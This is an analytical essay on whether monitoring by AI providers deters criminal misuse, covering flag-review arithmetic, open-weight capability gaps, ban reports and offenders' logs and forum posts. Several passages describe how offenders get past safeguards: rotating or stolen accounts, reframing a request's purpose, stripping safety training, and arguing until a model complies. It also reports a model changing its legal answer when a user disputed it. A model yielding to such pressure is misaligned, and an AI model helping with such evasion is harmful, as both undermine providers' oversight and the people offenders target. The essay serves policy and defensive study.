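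Both detection rates probably overstate the risk of detection for a determined offender, and are a better guide to the risk for a novice. A single language model wrote all the agents' replies in the Pramod benchmark, and its authors warn that good results on it do not show robustness against deliberate adversaries. Alfano and colleagues did replay recorded attacks that had got past Beam's safeguards. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had never faced the probe and so could not adapt to it.

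### Why false alarms set the limit

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a month and 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000, are malicious. A monitor that detects 93% of the malicious sessions raises 930 true flags. If it also flags 5% of the 9,999,000 legitimate sessions, it raises about 500,000 false ones, so only one flag in 539 is correct.

The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule. If a share *m* of sessions is malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

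*md* / (*md* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

When *m* is very small, *f* matters much more than *d*. Raising detection from 93% to 99% would add 60 true flags and remove none of the 500,000 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to the 0.56% that Alfano and colleagues measured on everyday coding would remove about 444,000 false flags. The false-alarm rate across a provider's traffic is probably between those two figures, since some customers do legitimate security work.

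Someone has to read these flags before the provider takes any serious action. Assume that a flag takes ten minutes to review and that the provider employs 20 reviewers for 160 hours a month each. Together they can read 19,200 flags. If they pick flags at random, a malicious session's chance of being reviewed is

*d* × (flags reviewed ÷ flags raised).

The table shows the result in three cases. In the third, a second automated check keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 98% of the false ones.

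| Monitor | Flags a month | Flags per malicious session caught | Chance of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% detection, 5% false alarms | 500,880 | 539 | 3.6% |
| 93% detection, 0.56% false alarms | 56,924 | 61 | 31% |
| First monitor plus a second check | 10,836 | 13 | 84% |

In the first case, raising detection to 99% would increase the chance of review only from 3.6% to 3.8%, while hiring 20 more reviewers would double that chance. Reading every flag would take about 520 reviewers. A company could therefore announce a much better detection rate without making offenders noticeably more likely to be penalized.

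The difference is large enough to change whether the novice in the earlier payoff table uses the hosted model. The novice gives it up only when the risk of a sanction exceeds 22.5%. With the same 20 reviewers, the risk is far below that threshold in the first case and above it in the second, assuming that every correct flag leads to a sanction and the novice knows the odds.

Of the improvements, the second check requires the fewest resources, but its benefit would probably be smaller than the table shows because the calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the first monitor wrongly flags a legitimate security question, the second is likely to flag it too. Reviewers can also do better by starting with the highest scores instead of picking at random, though they would then reach the subtler offenders last.

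Repeat offenders face a higher risk. At 3.6% a session, the chance that a reviewer opens at least one of ten sessions of misuse is about 30%, if the chances are independent. If the provider can connect that session to the other nine, one review exposes all of them, which is another reason to examine account histories.

The provider could avoid the queue by banning every flagged account automatically. This would raise the chance of a ban to 93%, but in the first case the provider would act against about 538 legitimate sessions for each malicious one. A monitor far too inaccurate to justify automatic bans can still be accurate enough to block requests, because a wrongly blocked customer loses an answer and can rephrase the question.

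### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers have measured the other quantity, the capability gap, more often. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first analysis of the gap in computer attacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

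AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to technically minded beginners to those for experts with more than ten years' experience. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four months on the short tasks and by nearly seven on the network attack. AISI trusts the network result less because it had fewer such simulations.

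The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks. The research group Epoch AI gives more recent estimates of cyber capability on its page *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag |
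|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |

The figures do not show that the lag narrowed steadily. AISI's estimate of the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's newer range. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The organisations use different tests, so small differences between their figures mean little.

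Biology is much less well measured. CAISI's science tests mix biology with physics and chemistry, and one is too easy to show clear differences between the best models. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on it, compared with 95.5% for the best closed model. On a harder test, the scores were 74.5% and 83%. CAISI also asked the models sensitive biological questions, and GLM-5.2 answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so this test measures willingness to help rather than ability.

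AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models already outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and estimated that open models generally lag closed ones by four to eight months. If the same lag holds in biology, open-weight models have probably reached that level or soon will. But neither finding shows how much the models' advice would help someone build a working weapon.

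### How a score becomes a number of months

The simplest method compares release dates. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) finds the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and counts the time between the two releases. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. It scored 51 on the index used, the same level as GPT-5.4, while the best closed model had reached 60.

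CAISI uses a statistical method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* has a difficulty δ. The chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together, then finds when American models first reached the open-weight model's ability. The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro seemed about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, but it was eight months behind on the set CAISI had chosen in advance, which included unpublished tests.

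A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that the average four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its capability index. It estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year over the long run, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The most likely explanation is that the leading models had recently been improving faster than usual, so each month of lag meant a larger difference in ability.

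### Why months are a poor measure of harm

An offender cares whether a model can do a particular job, and the same eight-month lag can matter much more for some jobs than for others. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then a leading closed model, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If CAISI's formula holds, GPT-5.5 has a 99.6% success rate on a task that DeepSeek's model completes 95% of the time, a difference that few offenders would notice. On a task that DeepSeek's model completes 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 has a 78% success rate.

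Tests show the same pattern on the hardest tasks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer released the parameters. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. In a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the most capable closed models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A model that never gains full control is no substitute for an offender who needs it, even if the model is only a few months behind the best closed ones.

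The security company Irregular found that the remaining gap is less in knowledge than in the ability to keep a long operation going after setbacks. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on Irregular's hardest scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. A skilled criminal could perhaps keep an operation going when the model fails to, and so gain more from an open-weight model than a novice would.

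The remaining gap does not necessarily prevent serious harm either. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, but in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox, a widely used browser, into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Most of these comparisons also leave out refusals. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, but an offender would face those safeguards. On one set of difficult hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. If GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked more than 44% of the puzzles it could otherwise solve, GLM-5.2 would be more useful to someone without approved access. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building attacks. The measured gap is therefore larger than the difference between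 *V*ₕ and *V*ₒ in the earlier payoffs, which already account for refusals.

Price is not much of an obstacle to switching to open-weight models. At advertised rates, a run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Which models help with terrorism

Willingness to help varies between models of similar ability. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorist use of technology, launched a benchmark of this kind at the United Nations on 1 July. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the journal CTC Sentinel, describes the pilot. The testers put single questions to 27 models, without following up after a refusal, and graded nearly 2,500 responses.

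About a third of the responses gave more help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack than a web search would. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but then answered it. They refused around 80% of questions about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning.

Changing only the stated purpose of a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Refusals are particularly vulnerable to this because a model that sees one message has little evidence of the user's purpose beyond what the user says. A reviewer with access to the account's history may have more evidence.

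Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, ranked as the safest. The article concludes that the division between open and closed models "is not the fault line". That may be right about refusals, but only four of the 27 models were closed, so the pilot is weak evidence for comparing the two groups. It also did not measure how likely a provider was to flag or ban someone who asked such questions, which is the biggest difference between hosted and privately run models.

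The pilot also included two models with their safety training deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have removed refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, though the process can make a model less capable. An open-weight model's original refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can get from it.

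Size is a more practical obstacle. According to the article, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for home hardware. Its users would have to rent computers or rely on a third-party host, which may be able to see what they ask. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier. Someone who uses only their own computer may therefore be about a year behind the best hosted models, compared with four to eight months for the largest open-weight models.

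## What providers' own reports show

Tests measure what monitors can catch, but they mostly use simulated misuse. The companies that run hosted models also publish accounts of real customers they have banned. Monitoring did not stop these people from trying. Many returned after a ban or had spare accounts ready, and some had worked undisturbed for weeks before the provider caught them. However, the reports probably make deterrence look weaker than it is, because companies pick their most striking cases and cannot count the people who never tried.

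### 832 banned accounts

The largest set of cases comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The study excludes other accounts banned for the same reason because there was too little detail to match the users' activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that computer intruders use.

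Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

Guru and colleagues take this mainly as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Better detection could explain the entire rise. Even with an unchanged mix of offenders, the share would have risen this much if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as good at catching higher-risk users relative to lower-risk ones.

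Deterring beginners would also raise the share of higher-risk users among those caught. Suppose that Anthropic caught 67 low-risk users and 33 higher-risk ones in the first half of the year. If 41 of the low-risk users had then given up and nothing else had changed, it would have caught 26 and 33 in the second half, and the higher-risk share would have risen from 33% to 56%. An increase that looks like worsening misuse could therefore be partly due to successful deterrence.

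The scoring uses Anthropic's own classifiers and counts how much help Claude gave, so better classifiers or a more capable model could raise the scores even if users asked for the same things.

The best evidence of a real change is in what users asked for. Requests to find user accounts on a network, which usually means the intruder is already inside, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, and requests for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Requests to build malware and other tools fell by 12%, and requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%. But these shifts are modest, the most common techniques hardly changed, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. Misuse probably did become more dangerous as models got better at acting on their own, but the study cannot show how much of the rise this accounts for.

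### Counting accounts and counting people

OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it says it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. This figure reflects how many investigations OpenAI chose to publish, not what share of malicious networks it found.

Totals of banned accounts are larger but harder to interpret, because the number of accounts per offender varies widely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Alibaba's models, a practice called distillation. It also reports that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, rotated through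 273 accounts in ten days, that a propagandist in Bangladesh had 29, and that a consultant who designed a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service had one.

Those four actors had about 5,300 accounts, almost all of them Alibaba's. A provider's ban total could therefore double because one organisation automated its registrations, even if no more people were misusing the service. The total also has to be compared with the number of users. If bans double while users triple, the ban rate falls by a third.

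OpenAI saw people use ChatGPT to check for scams millions of times a month, and estimated that they did so up to three times as often as people used it to run scams. Even if "millions" means only two million, that implies at least about 670,000 uses for scams a month. Whatever deterrence OpenAI's monitoring achieved, many fraudsters were evidently still willing to risk using ChatGPT.

### What the offenders seemed to expect

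The operator in Bangladesh seems to have accepted bans as a routine part of the work. Anthropic found that they switched among the 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, while a program requested fabricated news in fixed batches. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories supporting the Awami League, a Bangladeshi political party. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the operator to open new ones. The operator resembles the professional with disposable accounts in the earlier payoff table, for whom a higher chance of losing an account makes little difference.

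Other users were careful when signing up for the service but took hardly any care once they had access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Iran, so people working for or on behalf of three Iranian propaganda institutions registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. But they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in their conversations. Some of the documents they produced carried official branding. In a separate case, a user in China told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

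These users may have assumed that nobody would read their conversations, in which case a prominent notice might have changed what they wrote or led them to use another model. Or they may have known that someone could read them and not cared, since a government employee in Tehran has little to fear from an American company or court. A notice would then have had almost no effect. The reports don't show which explanation is right, and it may well differ between users.

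Users of about 84% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had sought help with avoiding detection, mainly by their victims' defences, yet they sent these requests to a company that scans prompts. OpenAI banned a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitories. Some of its operators asked the model about the criminal penalties for online scams, so they were thinking about punishment, but apparently not about the chance that the question would reveal their work to OpenAI.

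Most offenders may be more careful than this. People who name their employer are much easier to identify, so they are probably overrepresented in reports that describe who was responsible. A more cautious user might appear as an unattributed account or not appear at all.

### Stolen access

An offender can also keep using a hosted model through someone else's account, so that the blame falls on that customer. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The hacktivist gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform.

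A thief can resell stolen keys or use them at the customer's expense, and the activity then looks like the customer's own. In the earlier payoff formula, stolen access therefore lowers both the cost of using the hosted model and the thief's chance of being sanctioned.

This could matter most for the group that would lose a lot from exposure. In the earlier example, a 10% risk of losing 400 drove it from a hosted model worth 50 to an open-weight one with a payoff of 25. If stolen keys cut the cost to zero and the risk to 2%, the hosted model is worth 50 − 0.02 × 400 = 42, and the group returns to it. These new figures are also invented, and they leave out the risk of stealing the keys. Monitoring would then have led the group to change how it accesses the hosted model instead of switching to an open-weight one.

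The criminals' priorities suggest that they consider the best hosted models worth this trouble. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. The group could have downloaded an open-weight model if one had been good enough.

When someone steals a customer's credentials, the customer may also detect the misuse, because they are billed for it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands and underground markets for stolen credentials. A customer will probably notice a bill of that size, but a thief who makes only a few requests a day could go unnoticed for a long time. If the provider bans the account without discovering the theft, the victim loses access and the thief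 moves to another key.

Some groups pool ordinary accounts instead. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two China-linked groups that tried or used publicly available tools to do this. One group's tool opened paid accounts automatically, and the other's combined accounts from several AI companies. Google believes that such methods protect users from bans.

### How quickly providers act

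Tyler ranked the speed of punishment second to its perceived certainty. Providers rarely publish how long they take to ban a user after the first violation, but some cases in Anthropic's report give a minimum.

| Case | Known period of misuse | What happened in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | A month | Access to at least 14 organisations |
| Extortionists using one victim's key | About three weeks | Attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain |
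| Fraudulent dating apps | At least two weeks | AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people |
| Bird flu researcher in an unsupported region | Several weeks | Thousands of messages, largely on planning and data analysis |

Influence operations could last longer. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, which were publishing nearly identical articles by 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so this one apparently ran for at least two and a half months. The network had published at least 8,913 articles by the time Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic says it acted early, meaning before the network had gained a real audience.

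Some of the attacks took far less time than these delays. One of the extortion group's intrusions went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Another took about three hours to go from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems. A reviewer who opened the logs the next morning could have helped the victim recover, but would have been too late to prevent the theft.

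A simple model shows why this matters for deterrence policy. If an operation would do its harm evenly over a period *T*, and the provider stops it for good after a time *t*, the share of harm interrupted is

*b* = 1 − *t*/*T*.

The value of *b* is about 0.92 for a propaganda campaign planned to last a year and stopped after a month, and zero for a three-hour intrusion found the next day. In the earlier example, an actor would do 10 units of harm on a hosted model and 7 on an open-weight one. With those figures, a propagandist who stays on the hosted model does less than 1 unit of harm, so scaring them off raises the harm to 7 if they move to an open-weight model. An intruder who stays does all 10, so scaring them off reduces harm even if they move. Announced monitoring is therefore easier to justify against fast crimes, and quiet monitoring against slow ones.

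The formula overstates the effect of bans because it doesn't account for actors who return or for work that remains useful after a ban. The Malian surveillance platform ran on the customer's own machines with a local model, so Anthropic's ban stopped its development but not its use. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets had already built simulation software that did not need Claude.

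Providers block requests much faster than they ban accounts. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators then took longer to trace the platform behind the request and ban its accounts. Users may therefore learn within seconds that a model will not help them, but find out only much later, if ever, that somebody has been investigating them.

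### What banned actors did next

The platform behind the chikungunya request served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Its operator regained access within days of the bans, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Other actors responded similarly.

| Actor | Provider's action | What the actor did next |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for life scientists | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | Returned within days |
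| Alibaba, according to Anthropic | Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts | Quickly moved its traffic to a second set |
| "Stop News", a Russian influence operation | OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 | Returned to ChatGPT and used other companies' video tools |
| "A2Z", an influence operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | The actor was linked to an operation on Claude |
| Large scam centres | OpenAI banned their accounts | Very often tried to restart with altered behaviour |

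Bans interrupted these operations but seldom ended them, as the seizures of attack-for-hire services would suggest. However, these cases are weak evidence about banned users in general, because Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Such a report is unlikely to include a fraudster who loses an account and gives up, so nearly every actor in it could have returned even if most banned people never did.

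Some of the returning actors changed their methods. OpenAI found that Stop News, which had once produced an unusual number of AI-generated images, now made relatively few with ChatGPT. The French government agency VIGINUM dated the decline to the publication of OpenAI's and Meta's reports on the operation. This may be restrictive deterrence, like the shorter intrusions on decoy computers with warning banners. But the operators may have worried more about the public recognising the images than about being banned by OpenAI.

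Displacement can also be partial, as the life scientists' platform shows. Its developer began sending more permissive models the requests that Claude was likely to refuse, but kept using Claude for other work on the project. The developer made the change because refusals annoyed the platform's customers, and apparently not because of the risk of another ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. A count of actors who have left a provider would miss partial displacement, because a user can send the most harmful requests elsewhere and keep the account active.

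### Why the strongest models had no cyber cases

Anthropic reports that it found malicious cyber activity only on its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. There are better explanations for this difference than monitoring deterring attackers, even though Anthropic keeps records of all use of Fable and Mythos for 30 days.

Most potential offenders could not use Mythos, because Anthropic does not offer it to the general public. Fable is generally available, but probably had been for less than half of the nine months the report covers, since the retention rule for these models took effect only on 9 June 2026. Investigators also need time to find an operation, so they might not have found some misuse from July or August before the report appeared in September.

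With so few cases, chance could explain much of this result. The report's cyber chapter describes six main groups. Suppose their activity was spread evenly over the nine months, Fable was available for three of them, and a quarter of attackers would have chosen it if nothing had discouraged them. Each group would then have had a 1 in 12 chance of using Fable, and the chance that none of the six used it would be 59%. This calculation applies if Anthropic's statement covers only the published cases. If the company also found no attackers using Fable in all its other cyber investigations, chance is a less likely explanation.

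Direct evidence supports blocking. Zhipu tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities through distillation, but Fable's safeguards made the attempt less effective and the company eventually gave up. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The bird flu researcher worked only with models in Anthropic's weakest class because classifiers would have blocked the work on stronger ones.

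Neither example is about ordinary hacking, but both are informative because the actors moved to models that were still monitored. If they had mainly feared detection, switching to a less protected Claude model would have made little sense. They seem to have chosen hosted models that would give them useful answers.

Anthropic could test this further by publishing how many harmful cyber requests Fable blocked. A high number would count strongly against deterrence, because it would suggest that attackers were trying and failing. A low number would suggest that they were staying away, but it would not show whether they feared detection or had simply heard that the model would refuse.

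### Telling the police

In most of these cases, the provider bans the account, improves its classifiers and shares information with other companies or the authorities. The hardest decision is when to report someone who has talked about violence but committed no known crime. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person in Canada whose conversations had described gun violence. Staff considered contacting the police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

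OpenAI then discovered that the killer had opened a second account after the ban. It said it had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that staff could contact the police even if a user had not mentioned a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the original account. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return.

The case shows that a ban alone can do little. The ban closed one account, but the user could open another, and it alerted nobody in a position to intervene. Nobody can know whether a referral to the police would have prevented the killings, since the police would still have had to decide how to act on conversations that took place eight months before the attack.

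It is also a poor test of deterrence. A person prepared to commit mass murder is unlikely to be put off by the prospect of a police visit. Referral would have worked, if at all, by letting someone intervene. The announcement of looser criteria may have more effect on people who are angry or unwell and want to talk about violent thoughts they would never act on. Some of them may now avoid a conversation that could have helped them, much as some people stopped searching for health information after the Snowden disclosures. (Whether the law should require such reports is a separate question, taken up later.)

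### The cases providers miss

Outsiders sometimes find misuse before the provider does. Tips led Anthropic to two of the nine influence operations it describes. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, pointed Anthropic to a radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's warning about a repeat offender on ChatGPT led Anthropic to a campaign producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

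Google has an advantage here because its security staff investigate intrusions as well as use of its own model. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the company's November 2026 report. Google reported that in the past quarter it had for the first time seen attackers use AI systems to find and exploit software flaws with no human involved. The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held stolen data and a program called exploit_agent, which was connected to several leading hosted models as well as local ones. Comments in one file labelled the access keys as for automatic exploitation.

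In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described the reverse problem. It found an attack that exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and was confident from the style of the code that an AI model had helped to write it. It did not think the model was Gemini, but it did not name another. If a company hosted the model, it may have had a record of the work without recognising it as misuse.

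Such independent discoveries could help to estimate how much misuse providers miss. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If providers ban *n*₁ operations in a year, outside investigators find *n*₂ operations that used the same hosted models, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

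Suppose, with invented figures, that providers banned 200 operations, outside investigators found 50, and 20 appeared on both lists. The estimated total would be 500 operations (200 × 50 ÷ 20), of which providers caught 40%. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but careful offenders are likely to escape both, so the true share would probably be lower.

### The people nobody counts

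Even a perfect count of misuse would leave out the people who decided against it. Suppose two providers each have 1,000 potential offenders. The first deters 400 and catches 300 of the remaining 600. The second deters nobody and catches 300 of the 1,000. Both ban 300 people and could publish identical reports, although 1,000 people misused the second provider's models and only 600 misused the first's.

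A falling number of bans is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that misusers were deterred, moved elsewhere, or got better at hiding. Companies also have reasons to report selectively. Every provider would like to seem vigilant, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation. The reports are more credible where they admit failure, as when Anthropic describes an operator returning within days.

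Providers could make these reports much more useful by publishing a few additional figures:

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Share of banned people found on the service again within 90 days, by type of misuse | Whether casual offenders stop even though professionals return |
| Median time from first violation to ban | How swift the penalty is and how much harm it can interrupt |
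| People or groups banned, alongside the number of active users | Whether misuse is growing or a few actors are opening more accounts |
| Harmful requests blocked per million, for each model | Whether offenders avoid a model or try it and fail |
| Share of cases that outsiders found first | How much the provider's own monitoring misses |
| Referrals to the police, and their results | How likely misuse is to bring a personal penalty |

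The return rate would be the most valuable figure for measuring specific deterrence, but a provider can count only the returning users it recognises. A rate of 10% could mean that 90% of banned people gave up, or that most came back unnoticed. Providers could reduce this uncertainty by comparing information about the users they ban, as OpenAI and Anthropic did informally in the Kenyan case, but they would still miss anyone who had moved to a model on their own computer.

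The number of attempts is a better measure of general deterrence than the number of bans. If a provider announced stricter reporting on a particular date and left its models and filters unchanged, it could compare the change in harmful requests after that date with the change at a provider that had announced nothing. OpenAI's policy change after the Tumbler Ridge killings might have allowed such a comparison for violent threats, but the publicity around the killings probably also changed what people asked chatbots about violence.

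## What offenders' own records show

Providers can't see where people go after they leave, but offenders' own prompt logs, forum posts and work reports sometimes show where they went and why. In these records, a move to a less restricted model usually follows a refusal. Many offenders know that AI companies keep logs and may talk to the police, but their usual advice to each other is to be careful what they type. Clear cases of someone leaving a hosted model because of the logs are very rare.

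Frustration with refusals and fear of being watched should lead to different behaviour. A frustrated user has no reason to stop using the hosted model for work it will do, and can take the rest to any more permissive model, including another company's hosted one. A user who fears being watched would avoid typing anything incriminating from the start, and would need a model that nobody else can monitor. The same user can have both motives, since a refusal is also a reminder that something is checking their requests.

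### Prompt logs left on criminals' machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a record of the user's prompts on the user's own computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of such records from people who seemed to be using AI for crime or unauthorised hacking. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the hackers mostly used closed models and had exposed the files online by accident.

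Talos describes ten cases in some detail, not counting a researcher whose work looked legitimate. It reports a switch to an uncensored model, meaning one without the usual refusals, in only one case. A Spanish-speaking actor had built an AI agent to find flaws in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and the actor spent a long time trying to persuade it before moving to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The agent then copied one app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

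This switch followed a refusal, and nothing in Talos's account suggests the actor was worried about monitoring. Talos doesn't say where the uncensored model ran. If it ran on another company's servers, that company may have logged the actor's activity too.

Others stayed and argued with the model. One person was building tools for denial-of-service attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model wrote the basic tools before it began to object, and the person kept insisting that the televisions were their own test machines. Another actor, who ran a bulk-mail operation, asked the model whether it was legal and disputed the answer until the model changed it. That actor was clearly thinking about the law but apparently didn't consider that someone else might read the conversation.

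A Chinese-speaking actor took care to hide from the victims, not from the AI provider. They told their AI assistant to stay behind a proxy while it looked for ways to watch live camera sites without an account. The logs of two sessions record more than 4,200 actions by the assistant. The actor also tried to get around the billing limits on a gateway to hosted models, so they wanted more access to hosted AI.

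Talos found that most of the actors could get a model to comply without any sophisticated technique. They therefore had little reason to switch to uncensored models, and stronger refusals would probably have pushed more of them to do so.

The sample is a poor guide to how many offenders use private models. People entered it only by making a mistake, and Talos collected the kinds of file that hosted tools leave behind. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 700 of every 1,000 offenders use hosted models and 300 use private ones. If investigators find records from 10% of the first group and 1% of the second, their sample will contain 70 hosted users and 3 private ones. Private users would then make up 30% of offenders but only about 4% of the sample. Careful people are also the most likely to fear monitoring, so the logs probably miss many of the people whom monitoring has driven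 away from hosted models.

### What forum users say about being watched

Criminal forums include some of these more careful people. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, analysed 163 discussions among 1,661 contributors on 21 cybercrime forums from January to July 2025. They sorted the content into topics, and some of the topics relate to why people choose one model over another.

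| Topic | Share of all topics coded |
|---|---|
| Getting past a model's refusals | 12.8% |
| Making the best use of commercial models | 8.8% |
| Doubts about whether AI is useful | 8.8% |
| Fear that using AI will expose them | 3.2% |
| Getting access through hacked subscriptions | 2.8% |

Refusals came up four times as often as fear of exposure. The published percentages fit a total of 250 coded items, so about eight of them probably mentioned fear of exposure.

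The people who did raise monitoring took it seriously. They agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic actively cooperate with the police. One told the others to imagine, whenever they opened a new chat, that they had been "summoned to the police station". But the advice was to leave out confidential details, and the same user assumed people would keep using ChatGPT. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which summarises the study, adds that users advised one another to rotate accounts.

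This is another case of restrictive deterrence. It may do little to reduce harm, and it leaves investigators with less to go on.

Dupont and colleagues conclude that offenders value open models because they have fewer restrictions and because running them locally protects users from monitoring. The first reason is much better supported than the second. All three posts they quote here are about restrictions, and one praises Grok 3, which was a hosted model. How often people mention a model is also weak evidence of private use. DeepSeek came up in 28% of the discussions of legal AI products, second to ChatGPT at 52%, but people can use DeepSeek's models on the company's servers as well as on their own machines.

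The capability gap also kept people on hosted models. One user asked others to stop recommending local models, because they would never get even "1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial ones. This was an exaggeration in June 2025 and would be a bigger one now, but offenders choose models based on how large they think the gap is.

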